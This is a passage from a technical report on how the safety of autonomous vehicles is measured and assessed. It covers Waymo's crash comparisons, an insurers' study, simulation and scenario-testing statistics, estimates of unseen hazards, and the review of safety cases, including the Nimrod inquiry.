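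Many crashes between human drivers are never reported to police, whereas Waymo must report every injury crash of its own to NHTSA. The agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count of any-injury crashes by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in any-injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes. It acknowledges that the unreported share may differ between cities and that it can't easily put a confidence interval on the correction.

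Each crash is classified by the worst injury anyone suffered, regardless of fault. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) describes a July crash in which, by Waymo's account, a car struck a pedestrian crossing a Los Angeles street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. If the police report records a serious injury, the crash will probably count against Waymo in its next figures, even though its car did not cause the injury.

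But Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, describes one such crash from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, a car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison would exclude this crash both because nothing hit the Waymo and because it happened on a freeway. The contact rule also applies to human drivers, but it favours driverless cars if they stop in dangerous places more often than people do.

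That article also examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo contributed to a crash, it was usually by driving too cautiously.

### The insurers' study

Waymo did most of this analysis itself, although it publishes the data and several papers using its method have passed peer review. Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has since provided one. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint published in July, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. The study had to take the mileage from Waymo, so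 it is not wholly independent. No federal rule requires companies to report their miles, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company.

Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding estimated crashes to the human count, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the machine count. They read 736 crash reports from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They usually decided no if someone complained of pain but left the scene, and always yes if an airbag deployed. Including the doubtful cases, they kept 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

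This is lower than Waymo's 95% mainly because it covers every crash worth reporting to the police, including those that only damage property. For injury crashes, the study found 81% fewer, against Waymo's 82%. The agreement is reassuring because the methods differ so much. Waymo's figures for itself and for human drivers are both about two and a half times those of Teoh and colleagues, so the two ratios are nearly the same. The agreement is also partly luck, because seven of the 64 Waymo crashes had injuries of unknown severity, or perhaps none, and counting these and the corresponding human crashes as injury crashes gives a reduction of 75%.

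The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, without weighting by district. Waymo's taxis probably drove more in the dense centre than the average local driver did, which would make the human benchmark too low. Waymo's weighting is meant to remove this distortion.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, by 3% in the study and 4% in the accompanying news release, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rate is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag's mileage figure. Two crashes over that distance are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and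 reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

The same caution applies to the study's result for cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that rate is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo's later count of nine injury crashes against a benchmark of 65 is much stronger evidence.

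Teoh and colleagues also point out that 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that open an airbag have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference in injury rates.

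### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths because it thinks it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its most serious category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counts there were fatal. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving any company's highly automated vehicles in the federal reports up to December 2024.

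How much this proves depends on the human death rate. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. But the national figure includes freeways and country roads, and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. On ordinary streets in the four urban areas, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's distance. If Waymo were no safer than either benchmark, the chance of so few fatal crashes would be:

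| Fatal crashes in Waymo's record | At the national rate | At the rate for the four urban areas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.3% |
| One or fewer | 21% | 2% |
| Two or fewer | 43% | 6% |
| Three or fewer | 66% | 15% |

Compared with the urban rate, a record of at most one fatal crash would be good evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than the average driver. With two or three, a regulator could not rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The urban rate is approximate because the study covers a different mix of cities and years than Waymo's miles do.

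The fall in serious injuries is indirect evidence that deaths have fallen too. If the same share of serious crashes were fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, deaths would also be down by about 95%, but nobody can check this yet. Waymo's share could be lower because speeding and drunk driving, which kill many people, hardly apply to a driverless taxi. It could also be higher if the software fails rarely but at full speed.

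### When the software changes

All these calculations treat the 271.3 million miles as the record of one driver, but Waymo has updated its software throughout, so the record is an average over many versions. According to Quartz, Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, which leaves about 50 million after that. If an update at that point had made serious crashes five times as frequent, the new version would be expected to have had about three over those later miles, compared with fewer than one for the old version. The total would have risen from three to about five, and the headline reduction would still have been about 91%.

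Less severe crashes happen more often, so they can reveal a problem sooner. Waymo averages about 34 injury crashes per 50 million miles, so an update that doubled the rate would be hard to miss within three months. This helps only if a fault that causes serious crashes also increases the number of minor ones.

Zhao and colleagues extended their method to ask how far miles from an old version can count towards a new one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which at a 90% prior belief was enough to claim that it is as safe as human drivers. The extra clean miles needed for the new version depend on how sure the assessor is that the update did not make the car more dangerous:

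- if certain, none;
- if 99% sure, about 19 million;
- if 80% sure, about 170 million.

An assessor who is 80% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one thus needs more miles for it than the old one needed from scratch. This is because the assessor was 90% confident in the old version's engineering, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. Beyond some point, more clean miles on the old version can even increase the number the new one needs, because they make it more likely that the old version was exceptionally good but don't remove the doubt about whether the new one matches it.

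Waymo answers that its mileage has grown so fast that recent versions dominate the total, and that dividing the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part for a statistical comparison. It also says that it does not rely on the record to approve updates. It first tests each new release against its own acceptance criteria, and later uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

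The second answer is better. A record of many good releases approved by the same process is a reason to expect the next one to be good, and could justify a figure such as 99%. Teoh and colleagues provide some support, since Waymo's rate of crashes worth reporting fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while its service was expanding. Waymo's cumulative percentages are weaker evidence of stability, because each new total contains all the earlier miles. Even an accurate forecast from past trends cannot show whether the latest change made the system worse, as Zhao and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper, so the next failure may be the first sign that it did.

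### New cities and freeways

Moving a car to a new city raises the same statistical problem as an update, and Zhao and colleagues use the same calculation for both. Miles driven in the old city count in full only if the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car.

Waymo's existing cities give some grounds for confidence, because its cars have performed at a similar level in places where human drivers do very differently. The human benchmark for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's own rate varies much less, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The percentage reductions are less consistent, at 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the benchmarks differ.

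This is little evidence about conditions that none of the cities has. Waymo acknowledges that the cities get no appreciable snow, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. It argues that comparing drivers in the same places automatically accounts for many local conditions, but it cannot adjust for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Waymo again argues that the approval process has worked so far and should work when it expands to new places. Teoh and colleagues are more cautious, saying their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

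Freeways are the largest gap in the operating record. Waymo has started driving on them but says it has too few miles there for a comparison, and plans to publish separate figures when it has enough. Until then, the 95% reduction applies only to ordinary streets. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways and interstates. Freeway driving also has its own hazards, as the stopped car on US 101 showed.

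### Choosing another benchmark

Both comparisons use the average human driver as the benchmark. Waymo defends this as the right benchmark for measuring how its cars change safety on today's roads, which is a reasonable question. Britain's draft principles instead call for comparison with sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers.

Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. In other research, it uses a model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the hazard to judge how well its cars avoid particular collisions. It has also found no public data good enough for a comparison with human taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

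A rough comparison with careful drivers is still possible. To match Waymo's rate of injury crashes, they would need a rate 82% below the average. For serious crashes, they would need a rate 95% below the average, or 85% at the cautious end of the interval. Careful drivers surely do better than average, but the 82% reduction would have to include crashes that other people cause by running into them.

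Vehicle age is easier to test. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human drivers, in a study that was still under peer review when Waymo described it. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively. Newer cars therefore explain very little of Waymo's advantage, at least in claims against the driver, and the risk subsidy that Koopman and Widen warn about seems to be small here.

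## Estimating risk where there is no operating record

Waymo's comparisons depend on years of driving with nobody behind the wheel. The developer of a new driverless lorry has no such record when it applies for approval, so an assessor has to estimate the lorry's risk from scenario tests, simulation, measurements of its neural networks and expert judgement. Each method leaves out part of the risk, and several leave out the same part.

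### Scenario tests

A scenario is a short traffic situation, such as a car cutting in front of an autonomous lorry on a motorway. Testers choose the speeds, the gap and the weather, run the scenario on a track or in a simulator, and see whether the lorry crashes. Each test takes minutes, while a lorry on the road might drive for days before anyone cuts in dangerously.

The tests give a failure rate for each class of scenario. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, turn these into a rate for the whole operating domain:

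total failure rate = f₁ × r₁ + f₂ × r₂ + …

Here f₁ is the share of real driving that falls into class 1, and r₁ is the failure rate in that class. With invented figures for a lorry:

| Class of scenario | Share of real driving | Failures per million scenarios in this class | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 98% | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 1.9% | 10 | 0.19 |
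| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | 0.1% | 100 | 0.10 |
| All | 100% | | 0.39 |

An assessor who ran the same number of tests in each class and pooled the results would get 37 failures per million, almost a hundred times too many. If pedestrians step out five times as often as the table assumes, the true total doubles to 0.79, even though the lorry has not changed. The frequencies therefore matter as much as the tests, but test reports often omit them. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software, for adding up failures from different kinds of test without explaining how the mix relates to real roads.

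Developers often report coverage instead, the share of the planned combinations of speed, gap and weather that they have tested. Zhao and colleagues object that even full coverage leaves the residual risk unknown, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Coverage also depends on how finely quantities like speed are divided.

Scenario tests are better suited to finding faults, though random driving sometimes finds them faster. Suppose testers spread their effort evenly over 100 classes of scenario and only one class contains a fault. They test that class ten times as often as random driving would if it makes up 0.1% of real driving, but only a tenth as often if it makes up 10%. Finding many faults may not make the lorry much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in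 5,000 years of operation.

### Random simulation

Another approach is to let a simulator draw scenarios at random, with the frequencies they have in real traffic, and count the crashes. This is called Monte Carlo simulation. If each run ends in a crash with probability p, then N runs produce about pN crashes, and chance makes that count vary by about √(pN). The relative error is therefore

√(pN) / pN = 1 / √(pN)

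For an error of 10%, the tester needs about 100 crashes. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs.

Whether this is feasible depends on the simulator. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports about 5,000 failures from roughly 800 million runs in three weeks, but the simulated car followed a simple textbook driving model. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial driverless lorry, and their 2,000 random runs took 26 hours. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years and cost about $1.6 million at the $1.20 an hour they give for a cloud computer. A developer could do this once by using thousands of machines, but could hardly afford to repeat it for every kind of scenario after every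 software update.

None of those 2,000 runs ended in a collision. By the same formula as for miles without a death, this shows with 95% confidence only that the lorry collides in fewer than one in 670 such runs.

### Sampling the dangerous cases

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on situations in which nothing could go wrong. Importance sampling simulates dangerous situations more often, then corrects for this by weighting each crash. The weight is the probability of the crash's circumstances in real traffic divided by their probability in the simulation.

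Suppose the lorry crashes only when the vehicle ahead brakes very hard. Such braking happens in one run in 10,000, and one in 100 of those runs ends in a crash, so p is again one in a million. The tester now makes the vehicle ahead brake very hard in every run. About 1% of runs end in a crash, and each of these crashes counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. The tester sees 100 crashes after about 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

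Subset simulation helps when nobody knows beforehand what causes the crashes. It splits the rare event into steps, such as coming within 20 metres of another vehicle, then within 10, and so on until they touch. If there are six steps, and each has a one in ten chance of being reached from the one before, the probability of a crash is one in a million. Estimating that probability to within 10% takes about 5,400 runs per step, or 32,000 in all. These figures assume independent runs, but runs that start from the same near miss resemble one another, so the real number is higher. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods, already use such techniques but find them hard to apply when a scenario has very many parameters.

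Both methods can miss a failure that has a different cause. Suppose the lorry also fails to detect white trailers against a bright sky, and that this causes five crashes per million runs without any hard braking. The tester's 10,000 runs will almost certainly include no such crash. The estimate stays at one in a million, with a stated error of 10%, although the true rate is six in a million. The stated error covers only the variation among the tester's chosen runs. Adding ordinary random runs would help, but the tester would need about 600,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these crashes. No number of runs will reveal the failure if the simulator cannot draw such a trailer against a bright sky.

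Warner and colleagues' experiment shows both the power of targeted search and this limit. They simulated a vehicle cutting in front of the lorry and distorted the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. One search program learned by trial and error which distortions caused collisions. Of its 300 evaluation runs, 95% ended in a collision, but it tended to find the same pattern of failure repeatedly. Another program, which repeatedly trained a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and more likely to occur in reality. In four of the nine, the lorry could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision.

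Neither percentage is a crash rate, because the programs were designed to cause crashes. They also varied only the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, so the search did not cover cases where the lorry failed to detect that vehicle or misjudged its speed.

### Testing the simulator

A simulated crash rate is useful only if the simulator resembles the road. A manufacturer can run comparable scenarios in the simulator and on real roads, then compare the results, to show the credibility that the new UN rules require. Zhao and colleagues give an example with illustrative numbers. The developer drives 500 scenarios on real roads and records 17 near misses, or 3.4%. The simulator produces 45 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.25%. The developer wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but these data give only 83%.

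More simulator runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance. With 102 near misses in 4,000 runs, the confidence rises to 91%, which is still too low. The developer then improves the simulator itself and passes with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs. The developer can now run 50,000 scenarios, and calculates a rate of 2.83% from 1,415 near misses, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

That interval applies only to the near-miss rate in the simulator, which the developer has matched to the rate on the road to within two percentage points. The real rate could plausibly be 2% or 4%, and another million simulated runs would not reduce this uncertainty.

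The comparison hardly works for crashes, because a sample of 500 road scenarios will normally contain none. A simulator in which the lorry never crashes would match such a sample perfectly. Zhao and colleagues say that a failed comparison is good evidence against a simulator, much stronger than the evidence a successful one gives in its favour. Confidence must also come from knowing how well the simulator models physical things such as tyre grip and radar reflections. They add that a simulator can match the road's failure rate while producing quite different failures. Near misses are a practical substitute for crashes because they are common, but a simulator that reproduces them correctly may still be wrong about crashes.

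### Why a network's accuracy is not a crash rate

Developers can measure a neural network much more easily than a whole vehicle, by counting its mistakes on images it has not seen before. But *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues on a 2024 expert seminar, calls a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction in terms, because safety is a property of the whole system.

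One reason is that mistakes repeat. Suppose a network processes ten images a second and misses the pedestrian in 1% of them, and the car hits someone only if the network misses them for a full second. If the mistakes were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. But successive images of the same person are nearly identical. If the network always detects 99 people out of 100 and never detects the hundredth, the probability is one in 100, even though the measured accuracy is 99% in both cases. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, recalls a similar failure in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training images included neither rain nor construction sites.

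Many mistakes are also harmless. It rarely matters if the network takes a distant bus for a lorry, or overlooks someone behind a fence. A network with 98% accuracy whose mistakes are mostly harmless could therefore be safer than one with 99%.

The accuracy figure also applies only to images like those in the test. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe several ways conditions can differ from the training data. Fog or a failing camera can change the whole image. Familiar things may have unfamiliar features, as when a network trained on summer images encounters pedestrians in winter coats. An object may also belong to no category the network was trained to recognize, such as a dog crossing the road, since one widely used set of street images has no label for dogs. Suppose the network misses 1% of pedestrians in clear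 weather and 10% in snow, and that it snows 5% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 98.6%, but about a third of the pedestrians it misses are in the snow.

Troubitsyna and colleagues recommend attaching measurements to requirements instead of components. For a car, a useful measurement would be how often it overlooks a pedestrian in its path for so long that it can no longer brake in time. This accounts for repeated and harmless mistakes, but not for changing conditions. Such failures are also rare, so estimating their frequency again requires a lot of simulation.

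### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a neural network while it is in use and slows or stops the vehicle if something seems wrong. A simple one stops a car when its radar detects something solid ahead. Much research concerns out-of-distribution detection, in which the monitor raises an alarm when an image differs too much from the training data. A network's confidence score is a poor guide to whether its output is correct, because networks often assign high scores to wrong answers.

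Ferreira and colleagues think this research has partly the wrong goal. Unfamiliar images are not always dangerous, and a network also makes mistakes on familiar ones. It may handle a strangely painted van correctly but miss an ordinary pedestrian in ordinary light. Ferreira and colleagues would judge a monitor by how many of the network's wrong outputs it catches. Koopman notes that a scene can also be new because it combines familiar objects in a new way. A person resting a hand on a stop sign's pole means something different from a road worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. A monitor that detects only unfamiliar objects would flag neither scene.

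Like the radar rule, a sensitive monitor will sometimes stop the lorry without cause. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one in 10,000 raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the lorry stops, but it then reacts later.

Assessors can also overestimate how much a monitor reduces risk. A monitor might catch 90% of the dangerous mistakes in its tests, which all involve familiar objects, but only 20% of those involving unfamiliar ones. If the two kinds are equally common on the road, the monitor prevents 55% of the dangerous mistakes, and the remaining risk is four and a half times what the tests suggest. The seminar's participants found no established framework for arguing that a learned component is safe based on how developers build it, and noted that engineers rely on test results alone. Koopman wrote in 2026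 that getting a robotaxi to detect when it needs help is still far from solved.

### Hazards nobody has seen

All these methods work best for hazards that someone has already thought of. The international standard ISO 21448 covers unforeseen hazards as well. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns the danger that remains when no part has broken and the vehicle works as designed. A typical example is low sun dazzling a camera.

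The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to find the unknown hazardous ones and then either improves the vehicle or restricts its operating domain. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for "low enough". They expect some unknown hazards to remain in any complex system, especially those that arise from combinations of circumstances.

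Whether extensive testing can uncover nearly all unsafe surprises depends on how many kinds there are, as Koopman (2018) showed with a simple calculation. Suppose a car has an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every problem it finds.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
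| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | very many | 1.01 million |

The two cars look equally safe before testing, but afterwards one has almost no surprises left while the other has hardly improved. Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail and thinks public roads probably resemble it. He also doubts that every fix works, citing a *Wired* report on a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

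### How often the next surprise will be new

A developer can find out which of the two situations it is in. The method comes from Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and biologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they have not yet seen. It needs only a log of surprises, sorted into types:

probability that the next surprise is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (all surprises)

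If a lorry has had 400 surprises during road tests with a safety driver, and 12 of them are of types that occurred only once, the estimated chance that its next surprise will be of a new type is 12/400, or 3%. This works because a surprise picked at random from the log would have been new to someone who had seen the other 399 only if its type occurred once, which is true of 12 in 400. In Koopman's table, the same calculation gives nearly 0% for the car with few kinds of surprise and about 99% for the car with many.

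If the 400 surprises occurred over 4 million miles, there was one every 10,000 miles on average, and a new type should turn up about once every 330,000 miles. If the engineers fixed every known type perfectly, surprises would still occur at that lower rate, so it is a useful estimate of what testing has missed.

The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates that the estimate's mean squared error can be as large as about 0.62 divided by the number of observations. For 400 surprises, the typical error in the worst case is four percentage points, more than the estimate itself. The error is probably smaller here because so few types were seen only once.

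When the developer stops testing also matters, because someone who recalculates the figure after every test and stops as soon as it looks low will often stop on a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. On logs of coding agents, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that fewer than one session in ten would contain a new kind of failure.

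The estimate depends on how engineers group the logged failures into types. If they decide that the 12 types seen once are six types seen twice, the estimate falls from 3% to zero, and if they count every failure as its own type, it rises to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest a sensible rule, which is to call a failure new if the fixes already made would not have prevented it.

The formula ignores severity. The 12 new types might be 11 harmless hesitations and one failure to notice a child, and the formula would count them equally. An assessor could apply it to severe surprises alone, but there may be very few. If only ten of the 400 were severe and four of those belonged to types seen only once, the estimate would be 40%, with a large margin of error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper bound on the expected harm from unseen events if an event too rare to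 detect could do unlimited damage.

The formula also assumes that future driving will resemble the driving in the log. Li and colleagues can correct for a change in conditions, but only if the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of task will become. The developer doesn't know this when the vehicles move to a new city, where they may meet local surprises that never appear in the log. Koopman's examples include chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, Halloween, and students running across a busy road from the bus just before lectures start.

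### Expert judgement

Without an operating record, the assessor has to ask people for estimates, because test logs don't show what fraction of unseen surprises would injure someone, or whether a simulator models wet tarmac well enough. An engineer can still give a probability, and a good estimate draws on knowledge of the design and of similar systems. But knowledge of earlier systems only helps if they were similar to the new one.

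*Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) reports the view from an earlier meeting that technical specialists are optimists by nature and so find it harder to check their own machines.

Practice doesn't correct this optimism, because nobody gets feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained and can adjust. An engineer who puts a failure at one in 100 million miles may retire before learning whether that was right. The assessor can ask the engineer to predict something that next month's tests will reveal, such as how often the safety driver will have to take over, and trust the engineer's other estimates less if the prediction is far off. This is a weak check, since somebody can be good at predicting common events and bad at predicting rare ones. Asking ten engineers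 who built the same lorry helps less than it seems to, because they will probably have overlooked the same things.

### Adding up the estimates

An assessor can combine all this in one model. Kodiak, a developer of driverless vehicles, says it calculates its overall risk this way and compares the result with human drivers. A search program looks for rare failures and supplies information to the model.

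Suppose that human lorry drivers cause three serious injuries per 100 million miles. The developer's simulations of known scenarios give two for the autonomous lorry, but that figure could be off by half in either direction. Judging by the test log, the lorry would also meet 300 surprises of new types over the same distance. The experts' best guess is that one in 1,000 of these would cause a serious injury, but they think one in 100 and one in 10,000 are equally plausible.

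| Serious injuries per 100 million miles | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scenarios (simulation) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Surprises of new types (test log and experts) | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2.3 | 6 |

The middle total of 2.3 suggests that the lorry is safer than human drivers. But if the experts consider their three values equally likely, the expected number of injuries from surprises is the average of 0.03, 0.3 and 3, which is 1.1. That raises the total to 3.1, which would make the lorry slightly less safe than human drivers. The two totals use the same evidence and differ only in how they treat a guess about events that nobody has seen.

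Both estimates may be too low for the same reason, so the high total of six should not be dismissed as unlikely. Dismissing it would be reasonable if the errors in the two estimates were independent, but the people who built the simulator may also be among the experts. If they have never considered how the lorry behaves on ice, both figures are too low. Troubitsyna and colleagues raise the same concern about combining evidence in a safety case. They discuss using the safety case's claims as the prior belief in a Bayesian calculation, but note that nobody has settled how to allow for measurements that depend on one another.

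An assessor should therefore report the parts alongside the total, with the evidence for each. An official who sees only the total, 2.3, might approve the lorry for every road. If the report also shows that the doubt is about unfamiliar situations, the official could restrict the lorry to motorways, where few pedestrians appear unexpectedly, or ask for more test miles instead of more simulation.

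## Reviewing the safety case and deciding on approval

The developer usually presents a risk estimate to the official in a safety case, along with the test results, the assumptions and an argument that the system is acceptably safe. A reviewer looks for flaws in that argument, and the official then decides how much of the requested approval to grant.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until a test or an analysis can support each one. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a pattern for this, in which the top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The pattern divides that claim into one about the operating domain and one about what happens outside it, since snow may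 start to fall on a car approved only for clear weather. Within the domain, the developer lists the hazardous scenarios, specifies how the car should behave so that none of them is too dangerous, and shows that the design achieves this.

The argument itself may also be open to doubt, for instance because the list of scenarios is incomplete. Hawkins and colleagues mark such points with black squares in their diagrams, and the developer has to give a separate argument for confidence at each one. They take the acceptance criterion as given and do not define "sufficiently safe".

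In an invented safety case for a driverless taxi, one claim is that the taxi stops for people on pedestrian crossings. The argument is that its cameras detect them, its brakes then stop it in time, and a separate radar triggers the brakes if the cameras miss someone. Another claim covers snow, which is outside the operating domain.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The cameras detect people early enough | 1 miss in 10,000 recorded encounters | Only 40 encounters involved wheelchair users |
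| The brakes then stop the taxi in time | 600 track tests without a failure | The tyres were new |
| The radar triggers the brakes if the cameras miss someone | 6 failures in 300 track tests with the cameras off | All the tests took place in dry weather |
| The taxi pulls over if it starts to snow | 50 simulated snowfalls without a failure | Nobody has compared the simulated snow with real snow |

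A reviewer can use the last column to work out how much each doubt matters. Even if the cameras detected all 40 wheelchair users in the test, they could still miss about 7% of wheelchair users in general, which is 700 times the overall miss rate.

### How a reviewer attacks it

A good reviewer looks for ways the taxi could still hit someone even if all the evidence is correct. The wording of the claim is the easiest place to start. This claim covers only crossings, but many people cross the road elsewhere, so the safety case needs another claim for them.

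The reviewer then checks whether the smaller claims support the larger one. The developer might multiply the cameras' failure rate of one in 10,000 by the radar's one in 50 and conclude that both fail together once in 500,000 encounters. But if the cameras mostly miss people in heavy rain, and heavy rain also makes the radar fail half the time, both would fail together about once in 20,000 encounters, or 25 times as often. Every number in the table would still be correct, and the dry-weather tests could not have revealed the problem.

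The reviewer also needs to check the evidence, and can ask whether the 10,000 recordings come from the current software, who selected them, and whether the developer left out any failed tests. Safety drivers' reports are useful here because the drivers were not trying to support a claim.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. The developer can remove a defeater with more evidence or a better design, narrow the claim, or leave the defeater in the safety case for the official to weigh. A week of tests in the rain might be enough to remove the one about the radar.

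### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people who wrote the actual safety case mostly assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified when it handed over its analysis. The review also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for endorsing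 the work without checking it properly.

The 30 years of flying were weaker evidence than they seemed, because engineers had added air-to-air refuelling only in 1982, during the Falklands War, and the earlier flights could not show whether it was safe. A developer makes the same mistake by counting miles from before a software update as if the update had changed nothing.

A team that wants to confirm that an autonomous taxi is safe will choose tests it expects the taxi to pass, while a team looking for ways the taxi might kill someone will test the radar in the rain. Both can produce a safety case with the same headings and diagrams, so a reviewer has to look for other signs of how hard the team searched for problems. One is whether the analysis ever made the developer change the design or give up a claim. If it never did, the original design may have been unusually good, but it is more likely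 that the team didn't search hard enough.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them shorter and less dependent on outside contractors. A new name may not change much, but an unresolved hazard is harder to hide in a shorter document.

### Putting a number on the whole argument

An official might want a single figure, such as 95% confidence that the taxi is safe. Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four claims in the table, all of which must be true. If the doubts about the claims are independent, the reviewer's confidence in all four together is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If all four doubts are the same doubt, it is 95%.

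The difference grows with the number of claims. With 100 claims at 99% confidence each, the confidence that all of them are true is 37% if the doubts are independent and 99% if they are all the same doubt. It would be zero if exactly one claim were sure to be false and nobody knew which. The result depends mostly on how the doubts are related, which is usually what the reviewer knows least about. A developer can also change the result by merging two claims into one, and the calculation leaves out any claim that everyone forgot.

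In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined the published methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. They showed that these methods can give implausible results and found little evidence that any of them would be trustworthy in practice.

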